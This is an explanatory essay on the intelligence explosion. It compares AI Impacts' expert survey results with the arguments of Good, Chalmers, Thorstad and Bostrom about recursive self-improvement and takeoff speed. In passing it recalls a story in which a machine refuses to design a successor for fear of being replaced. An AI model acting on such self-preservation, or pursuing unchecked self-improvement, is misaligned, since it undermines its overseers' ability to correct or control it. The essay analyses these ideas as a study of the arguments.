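# The Intelligence Explosion: What Expert Surveys Say and How It Compares with the Arguments of Good and Bostrom

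## What an intelligence explosion is, and what a survey can measure

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and each gain speeds up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later analysed how quickly this process could take machines beyond human ability. Nobody can yet check their arguments against a real case, so several groups have asked AI researchers what they expect. AI Impacts, a research organisation, runs the longest series of these polls, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when human-level AI will arrive, how fast AI will progress and what benefits or harms could follow, according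 to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company owns an AI system that can do all the work of its research staff and needs twelve months to build a successor that works twice as fast. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, the successor builds the next system in six months, and that system builds the one after it in three. If this continued forever, the whole series would fit within two years. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, the added difficulty cancels the doubled speed, and a new system appears every twelve months. If each takes three times as much work, the intervals lengthen from twelve months to eighteen and then twenty-seven. Only the first case, where the intervals shrink, is an intelligence explosion, although AI improves AI in all three.

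Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a wider term, recursive self-improvement, for any chain in which one AI system helps to build a second and the second helps to build a third. He includes chains in which people still do almost all the work, and those whose gains only multiply the speed of progress or soon die out. He expects something to stop any real chain before it follows the equations to their limit.

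Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration dramatic enough to compress years of AI advances into months or less. They note that training runs, the long computations that produce new models, would slow this acceleration because each can take three months or more. They also note that technology has helped improve itself before, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. In their view, AI might be different because AI systems would do a larger share of the work on the next generation. As evidence that this share is already growing, they cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Even so, they judge that the resulting productivity gains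 are still too small to start an explosion.

### Three predictions under one name

People who talk about an intelligence explosion may be predicting that machines will match people by some date, that machines will far surpass people soon afterwards, or that technology as a whole will advance much faster. Evidence for one of these predictions is often weak evidence for the others.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This standard is demanding, because machines that beat people at everything except rewiring old houses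 would not meet it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same name with a different definition, so their dates can't be compared directly with those of AI Impacts.

The expected date of HLMI has moved earlier in recent surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, in the combined forecast from the 2023 round, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 forecast. The 2024 round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, moved the date to 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

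None of those dates settles what happens after HLMI. Bostrom calls the next stage superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He calls the transition from HLMI to superintelligence the takeoff, and classifies takeoffs by how long they last. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses it for the point at which machines overtake people. A point has no duration, so a takeoff can be fast or slow only in Bostrom's sense. A researcher can consistently expect HLMI in 2042 and superintelligence in 2090, or HLMI only in 2150 and superintelligence a few months later.

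Faster technological progress is also distinct from superintelligence, and either could occur without the other. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems superior to people in general might not greatly speed up technology, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and developers have to comply with regulation.

A very large number of AI researchers might speed up technology even if each were no more capable than a human. This is the core argument of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it equalled the human total. This calculation cautiously assumes that every gain goes into running more copies and none into making each copy more capable. If the trends hold, a hundred years of technological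 progress would happen in under ten.

AI Impacts also uses that tenfold speed-up as the example it gives respondents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates it by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The actual acceleration would be less even, with mathematics and computer science gaining most and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, gaining less.

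### Probabilities that start from an assumption

When AI Impacts asks about superintelligence or faster technological progress, it tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asks how likely each outcome is within two years and within thirty years of that point. The answers are therefore probabilities conditional on HLMI existing.

A conditional probability can be high even when the condition is unlikely or far off. Someone who thinks HLMI is two centuries away may still give a 90% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. A low answer also doesn't mean that a person doubts HLMI will arrive. The chance of both events is the probability of HLMI multiplied by the conditional probability of superintelligence. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI, should put about 5% on HLMI arriving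 by 2047 and superintelligence following within two years, provided that the 10% doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

Survey answers about when HLMI will arrive can change without a change in answers about how quickly machines will improve afterwards. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of machines becoming vastly better than people within two years of HLMI was 10% in every round.

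### Why a median can mislead

To find a median, one puts all the answers in order and takes the middle one, or the point halfway between the middle two. A mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median has an obvious attraction in surveys, since a few wild answers barely move it. The price is that very different groups can share the same median. Take two invented groups of ten researchers, each of whom gives a probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI:

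| Group | The ten answers, in per cent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 | 10% | 10% |
| Split | 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 10, 70, 80, 80, 90 | 10% | 35% |

The median researcher in both groups puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%. Everyone in the upper group thinks a fast takeoff unlikely, but four out of ten people in the lower group think it more likely than not. Those four could all raise their answers to 99% without changing the median. Their answers do affect the mean, which is about 35%, but nobody in the lower group holds a view near that figure. Describing a divided population properly requires the full spread of answers.

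The gap occurs in real data too. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave far higher numbers than the rest. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. So the median doubled while the mean rose by about two percentage points. Much of this is probably because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many people answer either 5% or 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

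The dates for HLMI, by contrast, are calculated from fitted curves. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a headline date partly reflects the analyst's choices.

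### What the answers are evidence of

A survey measures belief. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to find out how opinion on superintelligence was distributed, since some people worried about it and others treated it as science fiction. A survey is direct evidence on that question. A few hundred answers can disprove a claim that all AI researchers dismiss the intelligence explosion, or that they all accept it. The evidence is about a particular group. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

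Researchers' beliefs are evidence about what will happen only if their knowledge bears on the question. People who build AI systems see each year which tasks the systems master, so they have some basis for guessing when others will follow. But nobody has seen what follows HLMI, and that depends partly on factories, markets and laws, which most AI researchers do not study. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path.

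Grace and colleagues add that when answers differ as widely as these do, few of them can be close to the truth. Studies in other fields have found that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when the errors cancel out. If most respondents share the same mistaken picture of how research proceeds, a larger sample won't correct the error. Survey answers should therefore be considered alongside other evidence, such as computing trends and economic analysis, which is also how Grace and colleagues treat them.

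### The puzzle in the 2023 answers

The 2023 round had three questions about an intelligence explosion, and each participant who reached this part received only one.

AI Impacts asked 299 people how likely a short version of the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent chose "about even chance" (41% to 60%). Another 282 people estimated the probability that machines will become vastly better than humans at all professions once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. Their median was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. The remaining 298 people estimated the chance of a dramatic rise in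 the worldwide rate of technological improvement, and their medians were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

The median researcher rated the intelligence explosion argument about as likely to be right as wrong, but gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. These answers seem inconsistent, because someone who gives the feedback loop even odds of working might well give a fast takeoff more than 10%.

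Each question went to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should hold broadly similar views, and the wording matters more. The argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect on technology within five years, while the 10% is the answer to a question about superintelligence within two years. Opinion on the argument was also divided. Only 24% of respondents chose the "even chance" band, while 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

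Grace and colleagues summarize the three sets of answers by saying that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. The thirty-year figures suggest, more specifically, that most respondents doubted the change would be fast more than they doubted it would happen. How far that doubt counts against Good and Bostrom depends on what each claimed about speed.

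## Good's 1965 argument, premise by premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made his argument in two sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote almost nothing about speed in this passage, which made his argument famous. Much of the rest of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which he thought would help people design the machine.

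The idea was already a few years old by 1965. In 1951, Alan Turing remarked that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", which Muehlhauser (2012) lists as a forerunner in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research lecture. He imagined people using a good enough machine to design a better one, and predicted an "explosion" from that point.

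### The steps of the argument

Written out separately, the steps of the 1965 argument are:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An intelligence explosion therefore follows.

For step 1, Good gave no detailed design, and he described his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, made of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, and to learn from reward and punishment as a child does. He also thought that ultraintelligence was only a little beyond ordinary human ability. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having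 children. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gives a longer version of this progression. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, Good wrote, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. He gave no evidence for these ratios, but they affect how his argument compares with the surveys. AI Impacts counts time from HLMI, while Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far beyond any person. If the gap between HLMI and that machine is large, a researcher could accept Good's whole argument and still expect a long wait between HLMI and an intelligence explosion.

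The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Walsh questions why the human level should be the threshold for rapid self-improvement. Good's argument provides a partial answer. The human level matters because people design machines now, and a machine that is better at design than they are can take over the work.

Few people would dispute step 2, but it covers only design. Building the machine also takes materials, factories and electricity.

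Step 3 has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any person cannot obviously design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, it is at most as intelligent as the best machine people can design. Since it designs better than people do, it can improve on that machine, and therefore on itself. But Good compared his machine with a single person, and large organisations design modern computers. A machine that beats every individual engineer might still design worse computers than ten thousand engineers working together. Its owners could respond by running many copies of it, if they had enough hardware.

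### The premise Good left unstated

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3. If percentages of intelligence are meaningful, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original machine. But the gains could instead halve each time, an example that Chalmers uses: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Every machine would still design a better one, and the series would never end, but no machine would reach 22% more intelligence than the original.

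The pace of growth depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the size of each gain in intelligence. At two years per generation, forty-nine generations take 98 years. Chalmers also describes a case in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and twice as fast, so the second generation takes one year and the third takes six months.

| Gain per generation | Time per generation | Outcome |
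|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | Two years every time | A hundredfold gain after 98 years |
| 10% every time | Two years, then half as long each time | A hundredfold gain in just under four years |
| 10%, then half as much each time | Any | Never a gain of 22% |

Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that each gain makes the next one large enough, or quick enough, for the improvements to keep building up. The 1965 passage supports this premise only with the word "unquestionably". Most of the later philosophical dispute is about whether the premise is justified.

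### Good on probability, date and speed

Good was less certain in his conclusions than in the famous passage. He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The two statements are consistent, because "unquestionably" describes what follows if the machine exists, while "more probable than not" also covers whether anyone builds it in time. In 1962 he had guessed 1978 as the date, "for what it is worth". Both dates passed without such a machine, which is a reason to distrust his estimate of how hard step 1 would be. It is no evidence about what happens after step 1, because nobody has reached that stage.

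Good came closest to a definite claim about speed in the 1962 essay. He expected an "explosive" development in science once machines could design their successors, and explained in a note that he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He predicted "giant strides every month" in medicine and other pressing problems. These claims describe the pace of science but don't specify how long the machines would take to pull far ahead of people. The 1965 argument has no deadline either. A rise in machine intelligence that took thirty years would be consistent with every step, although the word "explosion" suggests something quicker.

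In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. But a note to the essay suggests that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large.

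Good was also unsure whether the explosion would be good for people. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He called the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage.

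### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restates the argument with three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues for three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
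2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Unlike Good, Chalmers gives time windows, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He considers both cautious, and says that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In *The singularity* (2012), his reply to 26 commentaries, he stood by the overall claim.

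He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise relies on an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, since parents can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

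Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on AI research would be a defeater. He keeps the definition narrow on purpose, because the argument would be trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

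He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational: people may decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems may decline to build successors. Good had considered one such case, a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That addresses the fear of being replaced, but not cases where the machine doesn't want to improve or a government won't let it.

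### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise is a version of Good's argument that adds a thesis Good left out, the proportionality thesis. It holds that if one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by at least the same proportion.

Suppose that people create the first AI+ and that it is δ times as intelligent as they are, with δ greater than 1. By the proportionality thesis, a system δ times as intelligent as another can create something at least δ times as intelligent as the other can. Since people were able to create the first AI+, that AI+ can create a system at least δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to each later system, so after n generations, counting the first AI+ as one, intelligence is at least δⁿ times the human level. The steady 10% case in the table is the case where δ is 1.1.

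Chalmers doubts that the thesis holds for every possible system or all the way to infinity, but his argument requires only that it hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach AI++. The thesis concerns only the size of the gains, so he argues separately that they will come quickly, because AI+ systems will probably run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

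This argument assumes that intelligence can be measured. Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that if intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by a fixed amount every year on a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that his argument fails on some scales, but he argued that only scales that roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence are of interest. He added that the argument can do without general intelligence. It needs some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it, such as scientific reasoning. He says it is an open question whether they would rise together in machines. His reply seems right, because a machine that can cure a disease can do so whatever scale we use, but the choice of scale still makes any claim about "ten times human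 intelligence" hard to interpret.

The weak point is the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers observes that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that high returns at one moment are no evidence that they will last. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms succeed, but they show only that Chalmers has not established the thesis, not that it is false.

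### Diminishing returns

Thorstad then argues that the thesis is probably false over the long run. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

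Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. Besides giving the Turing example, he answers that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have at least some of an explosion's effects. This is a weaker conclusion than the arrival of AI++, though such gains may be enough for much faster technological progress.

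A better answer starts from one of Thorstad's own examples. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad replies that nobody can keep increasing spending like that. But in an intelligence explosion the machines are the researchers, so each success adds to the research effort. This loop dies out only if discoveries become harder faster than the effort grows. Thorstad notes that Davidson (2021) and Roodman (2020) build diminishing research productivity into their growth models, which many people use to argue for an explosion. So his objection shows that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but only measurements of the returns to research can settle whether it would.

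### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's next objection concerns the time each generation takes. Suppose that designing and building a new AI system takes ten months, and that faster machines can shorten nine of those months to almost nothing but cannot shorten the tenth. The process will then always take at least one month, however fast the machines become. Thorstad argues that nobody could make mining, factory construction or power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight. Step 2 is of limited help here because most of that work is not design.

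The objection is strong against an explosion in hours or days but much weaker against a slower one. In the example, the process still becomes almost ten times faster, which could well count as "explosive" in Good's sense of far faster than any science has ever moved. Thorstad says in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his argument supports only his earlier, milder claim that the process would slow down. A bottleneck that adds a month to every generation would delay a series of forty-nine generations by about four years, which matters little to Chalmers's argument because he allows decades.

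### Physical limits and the yield of better hardware

No growth process can continue forever in a finite world. Thorstad again uses the example of computer chips. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

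Chalmers accepts that there are limits but denies that people are close to them. He says it would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach the highest intelligence that physics allows. He expects the available energy and money to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks such systems would probably find more. His reply about evolution is convincing. His reply about resources is more speculative, because a shortage could stop progress long before the laws of physics do. Still, a limit would defeat Good's argument only if it were just above the human level, because the argument requires machines to far surpass people but not to keep improving indefinitely.

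Thorstad also doubts that better hardware adds much intelligence. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

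This is a problem for Good's suggestion that a machine could improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring equipment, and for his guess that doubling the cost would turn an ordinary mind into an ultraintelligent one. But the chess and Go results depend on the scale, as Walsh's point would suggest. Those games use Elo ratings, in which each gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Ignoring draws, a player 400 points ahead has odds of about ten to one, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred to one. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The objection also applies only to gains from hardware, and a machine that found better algorithms could become more capable on the chips it already had.

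### The burden of proof

Thorstad's more general objection is that sustained, accelerating growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated recent population growth and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

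How much evidence the hypothesis needs depends on how fast the explosion is supposed to be. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. He offers both as examples of exponential growth that is slower than most defenders of the hypothesis have in mind. But twenty years is within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, and Good set no limit at all. Chalmers would still need evidence to explain ten doublings in a row, but anyone who predicts that machines will go from human level to superintelligence in months or days needs far more.

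## Bostrom's account of how fast intelligence would grow

Good gave no figure for how long an intelligence explosion would take, and Chalmers allowed that it could take decades. Bostrom (2014) devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* to the question. He asks how long machines would take to become radically superintelligent once they had matched people in general reasoning, and he treats when they will match people as a separate question.

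### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In Bostrom's account, a takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with access to the information and tools of a developed country. He fixes the baseline at its 2014 level, so it doesn't rise if people become more capable. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual ability of everyone alive in 2014.

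Bostrom's interval is probably longer than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. The survey interval starts later, because HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, which puts it well above a representative adult. It may also end earlier, because machines could be vastly better than people at every profession without outthinking all of humanity put together.

He sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long they last, and describes how much time each would leave for a response:

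| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do while it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply the systems they already have, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing that they had not prepared beforehand |

The boundaries are loose. In the next chapter, Bostrom counts a takeoff of weeks as fast and one of "many years" as slow, so an eight-year takeoff could go in either of the top two rows.

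Along the way, the machine may also pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which its improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than people's.

### The equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each unit of improvement takes. If two equally good teams work equally hard on two systems and one system improves twice as fast, that system has half the recalcitrance of the other.

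Recalcitrance often rises as a system improves, because people make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places are left for them.

*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists the equation as true by definition. That seems right, because no observation could contradict an equation in which recalcitrance is calculated from effort and the rate of improvement. We also can't predict anything from it without separate claims about how effort and recalcitrance will behave near the human level. Bostrom makes both claims, and the case for a quick takeoff depends on them.

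### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom thinks most ways of raising intelligence are slow. Better nutrition has already produced its largest gains in all but the poorest countries. Genetic selection has no effect until the children grow up. People put enormous effort into making organisations work better, yet humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps only a couple of per cent a year.

Bostrom thinks machines could be different, even if reaching the human level proves very hard. Brain emulation is his clearest case. The first emulation of a human brain might need a hall full of scanning machines and new methods of interpreting the images. Once it ran, improving it would be a software problem, and programmers could try adding neurons in one region to see what happened. Recalcitrance would drop sharply, then rise again as the easy changes ran out.

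For other kinds of AI, he considers algorithms, content and hardware separately. He admits that he can't easily predict how hard the algorithms will be to improve. He suggests that a single missing insight might hold up human-level AI for a long time, and that when somebody finds it, the AI might jump from below the human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow but steady progress and the complexity of human intelligence. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* adds that one could tell the same story about any unfinished project. Both objections are fair, because Bostrom shows that a last missing insight is conceivable but gives little reason to expect one.

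Bostrom also borrows an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people think of them as opposite ends. A machine that improved steadily could therefore look stupid for years and then pass the whole human range in a month or so. This is a reason to expect surprise, but it doesn't show that recalcitrance falls at the human level, because the machine may be improving at a constant speed.

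Content means what a system knows, as opposed to how well it thinks. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less, so overall it is about as capable as a person. After a few weeks it has read the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent. Bostrom uses the term "overhang" for a stock of improvements that has not yet been used, such as the unread books in this example.

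There could also be a hardware overhang. If the first human-level program ran on an ordinary PC, its owners could multiply its computing power by thousands for about a million dollars, then run many copies or run it faster. Chips designed for the purpose might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

A reader in the same online discussion asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid. AI companies have since done more or less what this reader expected, training language models on huge quantities of internet text when the models were far below human level. Developers have also already scaled up their hardware. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Bostrom, describes a move from small academic projects to data centres that cost billions of dollars. Multiplying the capacity of such a data centre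 by a thousand would cost far more than a million dollars. In 2014 Bostrom had allowed that the first human-level machine might need costly supercomputers that were hard to scale up.

So the two overhangs Bostrom described most vividly have shrunk, though they haven't disappeared, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. But an overhang can speed up a takeoff only until it is used up, and the effort has to keep growing for the takeoff to continue.

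### Why the effort would grow

A fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance if the effort grows quickly enough, and Bostrom expects it to grow in two phases.

In the first phase, people make most of the improvements to the machine. When it reaches the human baseline, it attracts more researchers, money and computers. This increase would be largest if the machine took the world by surprise and a small project suddenly became the centre of a global effort.

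Bostrom's second phase starts at the crossover, when the system contributes more of the effort to improve it than the project that owns it and the rest of the world combined. From then on, any gain in the system's ability brings a proportional gain in the effort that goes into improving it. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. He says the doubling time could be as short as seconds if the improvements need only computation, but it would be longer if they required new factories.

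The evidence for the first phase is mixed. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy in rich countries, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technology, and finds surprisingly little relationship between them. This is a quick look at one field, but it suggests that a large increase in funding does not always speed up progress.

The distance to the crossover matters more, and the same notes illustrate it with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time on searches, so they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak to notice. If Google's products supported nearly everything its employees did, a 10% improvement might make them almost 10% more productive, and the loop would begin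 to matter.

An AI project also needs chips, electricity, data and ideas from outside, and a machine that supplied only a few of these would be far from the crossover. One participant in the discussion objected that people put increasing effort into all sorts of projects without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom's argument works well for a machine past the crossover, but it is much less informative about how soon a machine at the human baseline would get there.

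### How the shape of recalcitrance changes the result

Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant, the machine does all the work of improving itself, and growth is exponential. In the second, a constant effort from outside has been doubling the machine's ability every eighteen months, so recalcitrance has been falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months. Ability rises a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and at eighteen months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene before then, and offers both cases only as illustrations.

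The example below is also an illustration, and it is not Bostrom's own. It covers cases where improvement gets harder as well as those where it gets easier. Let I stand for the machine's intelligence, with a starting value of 1, and suppose that the machine supplies all the effort. The effort is then proportional to I, here 0.5 × I. Let recalcitrance be I^b, where b is a number that expresses how quickly improvement gets harder. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives

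dI/dt = 0.5 × I^(1−b) per year

In every case, intelligence initially rises by 0.5 a year. It rises by 5 a year, ten times the initial rate, when I^(1−b) = 10.

- **b = −1.** Each doubling of intelligence halves the recalcitrance. The equation becomes dI/dt = 0.5 × I², with the solution I = 1/(1 − 0.5t). Progress is ten times faster when I² = 10, so when I is about 3.16. Then 1 − 0.5t = 0.316, and t is about 1.4 years.
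- **b = 0.** Recalcitrance is constant. The equation becomes dI/dt = 0.5 × I, with the solution I = e^(0.5t). Progress is ten times faster when I = 10, so t = 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 years.
- **b = 0.5.** Each doubling of intelligence raises recalcitrance by about 41%. The equation becomes dI/dt = 0.5 × √I, with the solution √I = 1 + 0.25t. Progress is ten times faster when √I = 10, so t = 36 years.
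- **b = 1.** Recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does. The two effects cancel, dI/dt stays at 0.5, and progress never gets any faster.

| b | Time until progress is ten times faster | Intelligence after 2 years | Intelligence after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 years | The formula reaches infinity | – |
| 0 | 4.6 years | 2.7 | 3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 36 years | 2.25 | 72 |
| 1 | Never | 2 | 16 |

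After two years, the values in the lower three rows are still close, although one row leads to an explosion and another to steady growth. Someone who saw only those two years would have trouble telling which of the three was under way.

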